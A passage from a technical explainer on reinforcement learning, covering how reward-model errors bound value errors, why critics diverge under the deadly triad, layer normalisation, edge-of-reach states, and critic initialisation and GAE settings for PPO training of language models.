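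Gradual labelling still works well when an agent learns by trial and error and its mistakes are reversible. A language model usually has to sample an overrated response many times before training makes it common. People can label the response in the meantime, and a bad draft does no harm until someone uses it. Labels need to arrive faster than the policy changes, so it helps to keep policy updates small between rounds of labelling. Once the model can send emails or make payments, a single sampled action can do harm, so someone has to check the plan before the model acts.

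## How reward errors become value errors, and when values diverge

Many agents train a critic on the learned reward, and the critic magnifies the reward model's errors. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a constant error in the reward produces an error a hundred times as large in the value, but no larger. Value estimates that grow without limit have a different cause, and this can happen even when every reward is correct.

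### A bounded reward error gives a bounded value error

In the ten-cell corridor, the reward model predicts 1.8 for each step in cell 9, where the true reward is −1. If γ is 0.99 and the robot stays there forever, its predicted return is

1.8 + 0.99 × 1.8 + 0.99² × 1.8 + … = 1.8/(1 − 0.99) = 180

The true return is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Staying in cell 5 is worth 100 under either reward. By the critic's estimates, moving from cell 5 to cell 9 gains about 80, but the move actually loses about 200.

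The same sum gives a general limit. If the predicted reward is never wrong by more than ε, the value of any fixed policy is wrong by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

In the corridor ε is 2.8, so the limit is 280, which is the distance from −100 to 180. This limit is part of the simulation lemma, a 2002 result about planning with an imperfect model. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) construct a two-state world in which the error reaches their limit exactly, so no smaller limit can hold in general. They also show that an agent that acts optimally under a wrong model loses at most twice the largest value error, because the model may overestimate the policy the agent chooses and underestimate the best one. In the corridor this would allow a loss of 560, but the actual loss is smaller because the reward model is correct for cell 5.

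A critic that learns these values does not diverge. Suppose it stores a separate number for cell 9, starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way to its target with each update:

V ← V + 0.1 × (1.8 + 0.99V − V) = 0.999V + 0.18

Each update closes a thousandth of the remaining distance to 180, so the estimate is about 114 after 1,000 updates and 179 after 5,000. This long rise could be mistaken for divergence, particularly since no return can exceed 100 under the true reward. Telling slow convergence from divergence requires comparing the estimates with the largest return possible under the learned reward, which is 180 here. An estimate of 179 is within that limit, which means that the reward model is wrong and the critic is working properly.

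The discount factor affects how large a value error a reward error produces. With γ = 0.9 the two values of cell 9 would be 18 and −10, and with γ = 0.999 they would be 1,800 and −1,000. The ranking is wrong in all three cases, so a smaller γ reduces the value error without necessarily improving the behaviour.

Errors in a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, can distort values more than errors in a reward model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the usual bound on the value error from a dynamics model grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), and concludes that reward errors are not severe by comparison. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the dynamics model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong state at every step. The usual bound on the value error is then 99, when values can only range from 0 to 100. Lobel and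 Parr's tighter bound is about 50. A reward error of 0.01 at every step changes the value by at most 1. But this comparison is between small errors of equal size. The survey's conclusion does not carry over to reward models far from their data, because a reward model that extrapolates a line can be wrong by any amount, while a probability can be wrong by at most 1.

In most cases the limits are also far larger than the actual error. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derive a limit with the same term, ε/(1 − γ), for agents that train entirely inside a learned world with a learned reward. The limit held in all 525 combinations of environment, policy and model error they tested, but in the median case it was about 65 times larger than the actual error in the return. One reason to expect such a gap is that ε is the largest reward error anywhere, and a policy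 may never reach the state where it occurs. For example, a robot that stays in cell 4 has no value error, whatever the reward model predicts for cell 9.

Timor and colleagues also separate random errors from systematic ones. If the reward is noisy but right on average, policy gradient training still moves in the right direction on average, and more samples reduce the noise. Averaging does not remove a systematic error. A frozen reward model gives the same wrong number each time the agent enters cell 9, so its errors are systematic, and a longer run only moves the critic's estimate closer to 180.

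### What makes estimates grow without limit

Unbounded growth requires three conditions together, which reinforcement learning textbooks call the deadly triad. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists them as function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Function approximation means the critic is a network or formula that shares weights between states, so changing one estimate changes others. Off-policy learning means the data come from a policy other than the one the critic evaluates.

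The smallest example has two states and one weight. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, take it from a 1997 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The first state has a feature of 1 and the second a feature of 2, and the critic multiplies the feature by a weight w:

V(first) = w and V(second) = 2w

The first state leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so the true values are 0 and w = 0 represents them perfectly. The parameter w starts at 1, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, and the algorithm updates only the first state.

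1. The estimate for the first state is 1. Its target is 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the error is 0.98.
2. The update adds 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 to w, which becomes 1.098.
3. The estimate for the second state has now risen from 2 to 2.196, because it uses the same weight. The new target is 2.174, and the error has grown to 1.076.

Each update multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (2 × 0.99 − 1) = 1.098, so after 100 updates w is about 11,500 times its starting value. It diverges because each update moves the critic's target further than it moves the critic's estimate.

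Taking away any one of the ingredients stops the growth:

- **No bootstrapping.** If the target is the return that actually followed, which is 0, each update multiplies w by 0.9. After 100 updates it is about 0.00003.
- **No shared weight.** If the critic stores a separate number for each state, the first estimate rises from 1 to 1.98 and stops there. It is wrong, because nobody has corrected the second state, but it stays finite.
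- **Data that match the policy.** If the agent also updates the second state as often as its policy visits it, those updates pull w down by more than the others push it up.

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) gives a variant in which each state leads to either state with equal probability. With the same γ and step size, updating the first state raises w by 4.85% on average, and updating the second lowers it by 10.3%. If the updates are split evenly, as the real visits are, w shrinks to 0. It grows only if more than about 68% of the updates fall on the first state. The calculation uses the exact dynamics, so the growth comes entirely from the choice of states to update.

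In the two-state case, a wrong reward can start the growth of w but cannot change the growth factor, because the reward is added to the target and does not multiply w. If w begins at exactly 0 and the rewards are correct, it stays at 0. If the reward model gives the first state 0.01 instead of 0, the first update moves w to 0.001, and after 100 updates w is about 117. The limit ε/(1 − γ) on the value error is only 1 here. The limit is still correct, but it applies to the true values under the wrong reward, which this critic never converges to.

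Murphy says values can diverge because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed quantity. Ordinary training reduces a fixed loss, so the loss can't keep rising if the steps are small enough. In the two-state case the loss changes with every step, and smaller steps would only slow the divergence. Murphy adds that a linear critic converges when its data come from the policy being evaluated. Neural networks have no such general guarantee, and *Learning to Play* mentions a published case in which training diverged on data from the current policy.

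Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides prove that a linear critic remains stable on old replayed data if it learns from complete episodes, each sampled equally often, because the state each transition leads to then appears as often as the state it starts from. However, the critic then learns the values of the mixture of old policies that produced the data. The guarantee no longer holds if the critic is trained to estimate the values of the newest policy instead. It also fails if the agent draws starting states from the store but uses a learned dynamics model to generate the next states, since those may rarely occur in the store.

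### How often deep networks diverge

Deep Q-networks (DQN), the method that first learned many Atari games from the screen, combine all three ingredients. DQN learns Q(s, a) with the target r + γ × (highest estimate for the next state). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes DQN's success to two additions, replay of stored experience and a target network, which make training stable enough in practice. The target network is a copy of the critic that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally.

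A target network would slow the two-state critic's divergence but not prevent it. If the target network's copy of w stays fixed at 1 for a thousand updates, w climbs to 1.98 and stops. The copy then takes the new value, and w climbs to 3.92. The estimates roughly double every thousand updates, compared with growing 11,500-fold every hundred without a target network.

Van Hasselt, Doron and their colleagues tested how often value estimates diverge in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so any estimate above 100 in magnitude had to be wrong. In 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which has no target network, estimates exceeded that limit at some point. Estimates often passed a million, but they did not become infinite in any run and typically fell back below 100 later.

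The two-state example reproduces this recovery if the critic can also learn a number u that it adds to both features, so that V = w × (feature + u). The values first explode and then return to 0. More adjustable weights let the critic lower one estimate without lowering the other. But larger networks were not safer on Atari. With plain Q-learning, 53% of runs with the smallest networks passed the limit, compared with 67% of runs with larger networks.

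Relying less on the critic's own estimates helped most clearly. Including ten steps of real rewards in the target before the critic's estimate cut the share of plain Q-learning runs that passed the limit from 94% to 21%. Replaying surprising transitions more often, which makes the data less like the policy's own, raised the share of runs that passed the limit from 52% to 77%. Runs with unrealistic values usually played badly, but some reached values around 1,000 and still played reasonably well because the values kept the actions in roughly the right order.

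Longer targets have a limited benefit when the reward is learned, because all ten rewards in a ten-step target are outputs of the reward model. Longer targets reduce the influence of the critic's errors but do not correct the reward model's, so the estimated value for a robot in cell 9 would still reach 180.

### Why the critic's errors lean upwards

The target in Q-learning uses the highest value estimate among the available actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a state offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the critic's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 0.46 on average. With a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target averages about 0.457, when it should be 0.

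The same thing happened with the reward model on unlabelled states, but the critic's error also spreads to earlier states. The inflated target becomes the estimate for the previous state, where the agent again takes a maximum. If noise of the same size recurs at every step, the effect is the same as adding 0.457 to every reward, so the values end up too high by 0.457/(1 − 0.99), or about 46.

Maximisation alone gives a large but finite error, provided that the noise stays the same size. But a network whose outputs have grown tends to make larger errors too. In this example, if the noise grew in proportion to the values, a standard deviation of 0.7% of the value would make the values grow without limit, because γ × (1 + 1.54 × 0.007) is already above 1. This is a toy calculation, since real errors are neither independent nor proportional, but it shows how small an error can cause divergence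 when γ is 0.99.

Agents with continuous actions, such as robots, usually have no explicit maximum in the target. They train a policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly, which has a similar effect. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, derives a limit on the resulting bias for policies that keep some randomness:

upward bias per update ≤ γσ²/(2α)

Here σ measures the largest spread of the critic's estimates, and α gets smaller as the policy concentrates more strongly on the highest estimates. With σ = 0.3 and α = 0.1 the limit is 0.45, and doubling σ quadruples the limit. Özalp also argues that the policy keeps changing to exploit new errors, so the targets vary unpredictably even in an environment without randomness.

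One remedy, double Q-learning, chooses the action with one network and takes its value from another. If the first network overrates an action by chance, the second will probably not overrate it as much. On Atari, the version that takes values from a target network exceeded the limit of 100 in only about 10% of runs. Özalp instead subtracts a multiple of the spread from the target. Both methods address the critic's errors, but if the reward model itself overrates a state, two critics that learn from it will give similar values that are both too high.

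### A test for self-excitation

The two-state example has one weight, but a real critic may have millions. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) found a condition for divergence that applies to such networks. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions without acting during training.

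The analysis starts with how much updating one of the critic's estimates changes another. The gradient g(x) lists how much the critic's output for input x changes when each weight changes slightly. A small update that raises the estimate for x changes the estimate for another input y in proportion to the product g(x) · g(y). If the product is large and positive, the two estimates move together.

For each recorded transition, let x be the state and action in the data, and x* the next state with the action that the policy would now choose there. The critic updates x towards a target that contains the estimate for x*. Write X and X* for the lists of all these inputs, and G for the table of products between two lists. Yue and colleagues then define the matrix

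A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

The second term measures how far an update moves the estimates themselves, and the first measures how far it moves their targets. If u is the list of differences between estimates and targets, an update with a small step size η changes it to

u_new = (I + ηA) u

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The differences grow without limit if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one particular pattern of differences, so a positive one means that some pattern gets larger with every update. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation, because raising the estimate raises the target even more.

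In the two-state case, the only recorded input is the first state. The gradient is 1 there and 2 at its successor, so G(X, X) = 1 × 1 = 1, G(X*, X) = 2 × 1 = 2, and A = 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. With η = 0.1, the difference grows by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 1.098 per update, the same as before.

A does not include the reward. The reward matters only indirectly, because it influences the weights and the actions that the policy selects, and therefore which inputs end up in X*. This is the clearest theoretical reason to treat reward errors and value divergence as separate problems.

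In a neural network the gradients also grow as the weights grow, so the growth speeds up. For a network with two layers and plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that 1/|u| falls along a straight line, where |u| is the overall size of the differences. It must then reach zero, and |u| infinity, at a definite step. Yue and colleagues fitted the line to steps 450 to 500 of one run:

1/|u| ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144 × step

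The line reaches zero at step 605, and when the run was continued to that point, its outputs stopped being valid numbers. On the same line, |u| is only about 7 at step 500 and passes 150 just before step 600, so the values look fairly harmless until shortly before the crash. Value growth is therefore useful as an early warning only if someone looks at its shape as well as its size.

Most developers use the Adam optimiser, which limits the size of each step. With Adam, the theory predicts that the estimates grow more slowly, in proportion to the number of updates raised to the power of the number of layers. In experiments with three layers, the estimates grew roughly as the cube of the number of updates, so doubling the training time multiplied them by about eight. When the researchers varied γ, the runs with a positive largest eigenvalue were the ones whose estimates exceeded a million.

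Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used a similar approximation to study when an update shrinks the largest error, and built an algorithm that stayed stable without target networks. The newer work adds a prediction of when a run will fail. Its theory assumes that the policy's preferred actions and the pattern of gradients have stabilised, which Yue and colleagues observed in their runs but could not explain. The theory does not cover target networks that follow the critic gradually, or agents that collect new data during training. For most runs with a learned reward, the eigenvalue therefore explains the mechanism well but is not a proven predictor of failure.

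### Why layer normalisation helps

A critic with ReLU units extrapolates almost linearly outside its data, as a reward model does. Its gradients become large far from the origin, so a small change near the data greatly changes the estimates for distant inputs. In a two-layer network, Yue and colleagues found that an update that raised the estimate at (0.1, 0.2) raised it about 4.5 times as much at (4, 4). If (4, 4) supplies the target, self-excitation follows, because 0.99 × 4.5 is well above 1. In their diverging runs, the policy moved to the most extreme actions allowed, where such a critic tends to give its highest estimates.

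Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside each layer to have the same average and spread for every input, so a distant input can no longer produce enormous signals. With layer normalisation, an update at (0.1, 0.2) affected that point most and points further away less.

The two-state example gives a rough idea of why this works. If both features were scaled to 1, A would be 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and w would shrink by 0.1% per update. The critic would then give both states the same value. But in a real network, normalisation acts on hundreds of signals together and keeps their relative sizes, so most of the information is preserved.

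On a recorded dataset from a simulated walking robot, layer normalisation kept both the largest eigenvalue and the value estimates low. Weight decay and dropout, two other common regularisation methods, did not prevent divergence. Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. With only 1% of the recorded transitions from nine robot tasks, adding it to the critic raised the combined score of CQL, a standard offline algorithm, from about 50 to 300, but the scores barely changed with all the data.

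The older remedy is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, so that the targets come from familiar actions. In a maze task where a simulated ant had to reach a goal, a weak constraint let the values diverge, while a strong one limited the ant to behaviour too poor to get it out of the maze. Adding layer normalisation to the weakly constrained version gave stable values and good scores. It also let two online agents work without the slowly changing target network. Layer normalisation is therefore an easy precaution and probably a sensible default for critics of this kind, but it does not correct a wrong reward, so even a perfectly stable critic still gives cell 9 a value of 180.

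### Targets that no update ever corrects

Another version of the problem affects agents that train in a learned world model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines a common procedure that fits a dynamics model to recorded data, lets the agent practise in it from recorded states, and trains the critic on the results. Each practice run lasts only a few steps because errors in the dynamics model accumulate.

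Suppose the recorded states in the corridor are cells 0 to 4 and each practice run lasts three steps. The furthest run goes from cell 4 to 5, 6 and 7, and then stops. The critic updates its estimate for cell 6 towards a target that includes its estimate for cell 7. No run takes a step from cell 7, so the critic never updates its estimate for that cell. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states.

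If the network's output for cell 7 is 50 too high, the error passes back through the earlier moves, adding 49.5 to the value of moving from cell 6 to 7, 49.0 to the previous move and 48.5 to the one before. If each cell's value were stored separately, the errors would grow no further. But a network generalises, so, as in the two-state example, raising the estimate for cell 6 also raises the one for cell 7, which raises the target for cell 6 again.

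To show that errors in the dynamics model were not the cause, the researchers replaced the learned dynamics with the true simulator and changed nothing else. The agents failed on most tasks, although one would expect them to improve. The table gives some of the scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The first two columns use a leading method that lowers the reward where the dynamics model is uncertain.

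| Task and data | Learned dynamics | True dynamics | True dynamics, with pessimistic critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalty had been working by accident. The dynamics model is least certain far from the data, where the edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalising uncertainty kept the agent away from them.

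The rewards did not cause the explosion either. In the runs where values exploded, rewards per step stayed below 10, but explaining those values would have required rewards of around 100 million. In an earlier version of the paper, Sims, Lu and Teh (2024) compared the learned model's rewards with the true ones and found them nearly equal, for example 4.89 and 5.01 on HalfCheetah.

In a simpler test that isolated the cause, an agent moved on a flat plane towards a goal, practising for 10 steps at a time instead of 30. It improved at first, then began to aim for places it had never tried. From about the 160th round of training, it regularly reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. Inserting the correct values at those states alone, 0.4% of the states in training, allowed the agent to learn normally.

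The correct values are unknown in a real task, so the practical remedy is to train several critics and use their lowest estimate as the target. The critics' estimates are similar for states they have learned but vary for edge-of-reach states, so the lowest estimate for those states is usually cautious. The last column of the table shows the result. A broader set of starting states should also help because it leaves fewer states reachable only at the final step, but Sims and colleagues did not test this.

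### A critic that ruined a good policy

A critic can do damage without its values diverging. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, September 2026) gives a clear example. An agent chooses the daily drug dose for a simulated tumour that contains both responsive and resistant cells. The two kinds compete, so killing the responsive cells too early lets the resistant ones spread. A cure means 200 consecutive days with the tumour below 5% of its maximum size and resistant cells in the minority.

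The researchers used optimal-control theory to design a good controller. It waits while competition reduces the resistant cells, then gives full doses until the tumour is small, then holds the dose at exactly a quarter of the maximum. They trained a network on 500 episodes to imitate this controller, and the network cured all 30 test cases. They then continued training with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which a policy learns from a critic. Within 1,000 updates, the cure rate fell from 100% to 0%.

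The collapse still occurred in all 15 runs with different amounts of randomness in the policy, with another algorithm called TD3, and with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. A test of one collapsed agent followed the good controller through a successful treatment and compared the critic's estimates for the controller's dose and the collapsed policy's dose at each state. The critic's estimate was higher for the collapsed policy's dose in 96% of the states. The average difference was only 1.26, in a task where a cure earned a bonus of 10,000. The difference was largest in the final phase, which needs the precise maintenance dose.

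The policy collapsed without any reported value divergence, so a check for impossibly large values would probably have missed it. The collapsed policy looks reasonable because it leaves far fewer resistant cells than constant full dosing and keeps the tumour stable at about 30% of its maximum size. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it in the diagnostics. Here, only comparison with the known good controller revealed the collapse.

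Dimitrov and Spigler say their evidence fits the explanation that the critic caused the collapse, but does not prove it. They examined the critic after the policy had failed, by which time the critic had been learning from the failed policy's data, so its wrong ranking could partly be a result of the collapse. The study also covers only one simulated tumour, with three runs per setting. The reward was written by hand, so a learned reward had no part in the failure. The case is still relevant because agents with learned rewards often begin in the same position, with a competent policy and a critic that has yet to learn what makes that policy competent. Language models are the main example, although their critics often start from a copy of the reward model.

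### How a bad reward model can contribute

None of these training experiments varied a reward model's errors and measured whether the values diverged. Reward errors could plausibly cause divergence in three ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A reward model can draw the agent to states where the critic has learned nothing. Experiments show that agents move towards states that a reward model overrates, and Sims and colleagues showed separately that untrained values at a few states can wreck a critic. That the first effect can lead to the second is an inference, and the critic's estimates would grow without limit only if something kept data from those states out of its training, such as a fixed dataset or practice runs that end too soon. An agent that walks to cell 9 and keeps training there gives the critic the data it needs, so the estimate settles at 180. A large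 store of old experience could have a similar effect to missing data for a while. If the store holds a million steps and only 10,000 come from the new region, 1% of the updates fall on states that may supply a large share of the targets, much like the lopsided updates in the two-state example.

When a reward model changes during training, the critic's targets change too, and the critic can need hundreds of updates to catch up. *PEBBLE* reported steadier learning after recomputing old rewards, which is good evidence that outdated rewards disturb training, but not that they make the critic diverge. If a critic is stable under each version of the reward, and all the versions stay within the same range, its estimates lag behind but remain bounded. A change of reward could make them grow without limit only by changing the policy's preferred actions, and with them the matrix A, but nobody has demonstrated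 this happening.

The third route to divergence is a reward error with no maximum. The limit ε/(1 − γ) assumes that the error has one, but the error of a reward model that continues a straight line can grow indefinitely. If the corridor went on forever and the reward model predicted x/5 in every cell x, a robot that always walked right from cell x would have a predicted return of 20x + 1,980. That return is finite in every cell, but it rises by 20 with each step, so the estimates would keep growing for as long as the robot kept walking, even if the critic made no mistakes. If some input to the reward model could grow by 2% per step, such as the speed of a badly simulated robot, the predicted reward would eventually grow faster than the 1% discount shrinks it, and the return would be infinite. Most environments have walls and most simulators limit speeds, so infinite returns should be rare.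 Limiting the reward model's output to a fixed range, as the Atari experiments did with the game's own rewards, rules them out. In the original corridor, limiting predictions to the range of the labels, 0 to 0.8, would also reduce the value of cell 9 from 180 to 80, the same as that of cell 4, so the robot would gain nothing by going there.

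## Starting and training the critic of a language model

When PPO trains a language model, the critic is an additional copy of the model that predicts a value at every token, as Lambert describes. Developers commonly initialise it with the reward model's weights, because both networks take text as input and output a number.

This copying relies on extrapolation. A reward model learns from finished responses, and its loss depends only on its output at the last token, so training does not directly constrain its outputs at earlier tokens. But the critic has to predict the average reward an unfinished response will earn once the current policy completes it.

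*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured how poorly ordinary reward models judge partial responses. A model with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred of two responses 90.3% of the time when it saw both in full, but 52.0% of the time, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the first half of each. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 60.1% on the first halves. A model of the same size reached 88.9% when its training covered every token, which shows that the halves did contain useful information.

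### Why responses got shorter

PPO raises or lowers a token's probability according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the token was than the policy's average choice at that point. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Without discounting, it first computes how much each token changed the outlook:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

It then adds up these changes from the current token onwards, with less weight on later ones:

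A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the critic's estimates for later text cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus V(s_t). A smaller λ makes the advantage less noisy but more dependent on those estimates. The usual default of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used this default and a copied critic to train a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A rule-based checker gave a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning. Response length did not affect this reward, so the failure came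 from the critic.

The copied critic gave low values to early tokens, because to a reward model a text that breaks off early looks like a bad response. Suppose its estimates rise evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 tokens, and the response then earns a reward of 1. Every token seems to improve the outlook by 0.01, even if it contributed nothing. With λ = 0.95 the advantages are

first token: 0.01 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.95) ≈ 0.20

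ten tokens from the end: 0.01 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)/(1 − 0.95) ≈ 0.08

A critic that correctly predicted 1 throughout would give both tokens an advantage of 0. The bias is larger for early tokens because more of the false improvements come after them, so training favours those tokens.

The same critic also encourages the model to stop early, because the final token gets a higher advantage in a shorter response, whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the response stops just after the tenth token, where the critic's estimate is 0.10, the final token gets an advantage of 0.90 for a right answer and −0.10 for a wrong one. If it stops after 99 tokens, where the estimate is 0.99, the advantages are 0.01 and −0.99.

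When Yuan and colleagues fitted the critic to the policy's own responses before training, the responses no longer collapsed. This is good evidence that the starting critic caused the collapse.

### Rewards that fade before they reach the early tokens

The default λ of 0.95 causes a separate problem when it also sets the critic's training targets. Each target then mixes the final reward with the critic's estimates for later tokens. For a token 100 places before the end, the weight on the reward is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. At 1,000 places it is about 5 × 10⁻²³. Reasoning responses often run to thousands of tokens, so training moves the critic's estimates for early tokens almost entirely towards its estimates for later ones. This bootstrapping can make training unstable.

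With λ = 1, the critic trains on Monte Carlo targets, so the target at every token is the reward the response earned. These targets are noisy, but the critic can average out the noise over many responses. Yuan and colleagues found that noise harms the policy more than the critic, so they use λ = 1 for the critic's targets and λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages.

Full returns have a drawback of their own. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) splits the critic's loss on a response with T tokens into two parts:

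(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

Here v_t is the estimate at token t, v̄ is the average estimate, and R is the final reward. The last term penalises any variation in the estimates within a response. If the critic predicts 0.2 for the first half of a correct response and 0.8 for the second, the loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Predicting 0.5 throughout would reduce the loss to 0.25, even if the response did become more likely to succeed halfway through. With enough varied responses, the best fit is still the correct value at each token, but with limited data the estimates can vary too little.

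### Fitting the critic before training the policy

The remedy of Yuan and colleagues, VC-PPO, has four steps:

1. Sample responses from a fixed policy, normally the one from which training will start.
2. Train the critic to predict each response's full return from every token.
3. Check the fit through the loss and the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for. Stop when both have levelled off.
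4. Load this critic at the start of PPO and train both networks, with the separate values of λ.

The critic's loss fell quickly at first, as it learned the range of the rewards, and then slowly, as it learned which texts tend to succeed. Continuing pretraining into the slow phase improved the policy. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining and 30.1% with 100 steps. With 150 steps it was only 25.1%, possibly because the critic had overfitted.

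The paper reports a rise in the AIME score from 5.6 with plain PPO to 49.0 with VC-PPO, but plain PPO had a context limit of 8,000 tokens and VC-PPO had 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9 with the separate λ and 29.4 without it. The paper also lists a score of 29.4 for a run in which both networks used λ = 1, and the two entries are probably the same run. If so, the gain of about 12 points from 29.4 to 41.9 shows the benefit of a lower λ for the policy, and the gain of about 24 points from 5.6 to 29.4 combines pretraining with the change in λ from 0.95 to 1, rather than measuring pretraining alone.

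In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) kept both parts of the method and added five more changes. They also tested leaving out only the pretraining, a test that the earlier paper does not report.

| AIME score | Yuan and colleagues, 8,000 tokens | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without critic pretraining | Not reported | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ | 29.4 | 33 |
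| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Method without a critic | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO, a refinement of GRPO) |

Without critic pretraining, the responses collapsed as they had under plain PPO, and the score fell by 49 points. The losses from removing each of the seven changes separately add up to 123 points, but all seven together gained only 55 points over plain PPO. The effects of the changes therefore depend on one another, and the 49-point loss can't be treated as pretraining's share of the gain.

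One of the new changes adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

*VAPO* uses α = 0.05, which gives λ = 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. In the longer response, the temporal-difference error at the last token has a weight of 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.14, in the advantage estimate 1,000 tokens earlier. Using a fixed λ instead lowered the score from 60 to 45.

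At the first token, the weight is about e^(−1/α), regardless of the response's length. With α = 0.05, this is two in a billion, so the earliest advantages still depend almost entirely on the critic. Later recipes rely less on the critic because they use a larger α. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses 0.4, which gives a weight of 8%, and *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.5, which gives 51%.

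### When pretraining helps, and what data it needs

Later experiments disagree about whether a critic needs its own training phase. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that a randomly initialised critic without a warm-up made the policy collapse immediately in tasks with many turns. Setting the critic's initial output to 0.1 worked about as well as a warm-up, though the paper still recommends a warm-up in case the chosen value is wrong. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from warming up the critic on a small set of 1,460 problems, but still warmed it up for the first 15 iterations of their larger runs.

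Nikulkov found that freezing the policy for 25 steps while the critic trained gave clearly worse results than training both from the start. Those runs limited responses to 1,024 tokens and used λ = 1, which probably explains the difference from VC-PPO. With λ = 1, the critic only supplies a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward. A wrong baseline makes the policy's updates noisier but does not change their average direction, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token being judged. A smaller λ also includes the critic's estimates for later text in the advantage, and errors in those estimates do change the average direction. A poor starting critic therefore does much more harm when responses are long and λ is small.

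Nikulkov trains the reward model on every token, so that a copy can be used as the critic from the first step. Two extra loss terms pull each intermediate output towards the final score and towards the output at the next token. Using one model as both reward model and critic, without further training, reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, with similar scores from a separate reward model. In another version, a small trainable add-on adapted the critic to the policy. An AI judge preferred the resulting language model's responses 33.7% of the time and those from ordinary PPO 34.3% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain.

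If the critic trains first, its data can have the same gap as a reward model's first data. Shen and colleagues studied a model with 35 billion parameters. Before training, only 5.0% of its responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, so a critic fitted to these responses would learn that great length almost always means failure. Later in training, 61.8% of responses this long were correct.

They therefore pretrained the critic on responses from policies of different strengths. Early in training, it predicted returns better than a critic pretrained only on the starting policy's responses, but the difference shrank as the second critic learned from new responses. The final average over seven benchmarks was 80.8 with the broader data and 79.9 without it. The broader data also contained nearly ten times as many tokens, so this small gain may not come entirely from the variety.

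### Explained variance and its trap

Explained variance compares the critic's errors with the variation in its targets:

explained variance = 1 − Var(target − estimate)/Var(target)

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A negative score means subtracting the critic's estimates adds noise to the advantages.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the critic's explained variance while training a 122-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, some of which took more than 300 tool calls. For the warm-up, they trained both the model and the critic for one pass through a separate set of tasks, then kept only the critic. In the main run, its explained variance was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. Without the warm-up, a critic's explained variance was negative in 30 of the 58 logged steps. It began at −33.6, which means the variance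 of its errors was 34.6 times that of the returns. The runs also used different tasks and rewards, so the warm-up may not explain the whole difference.

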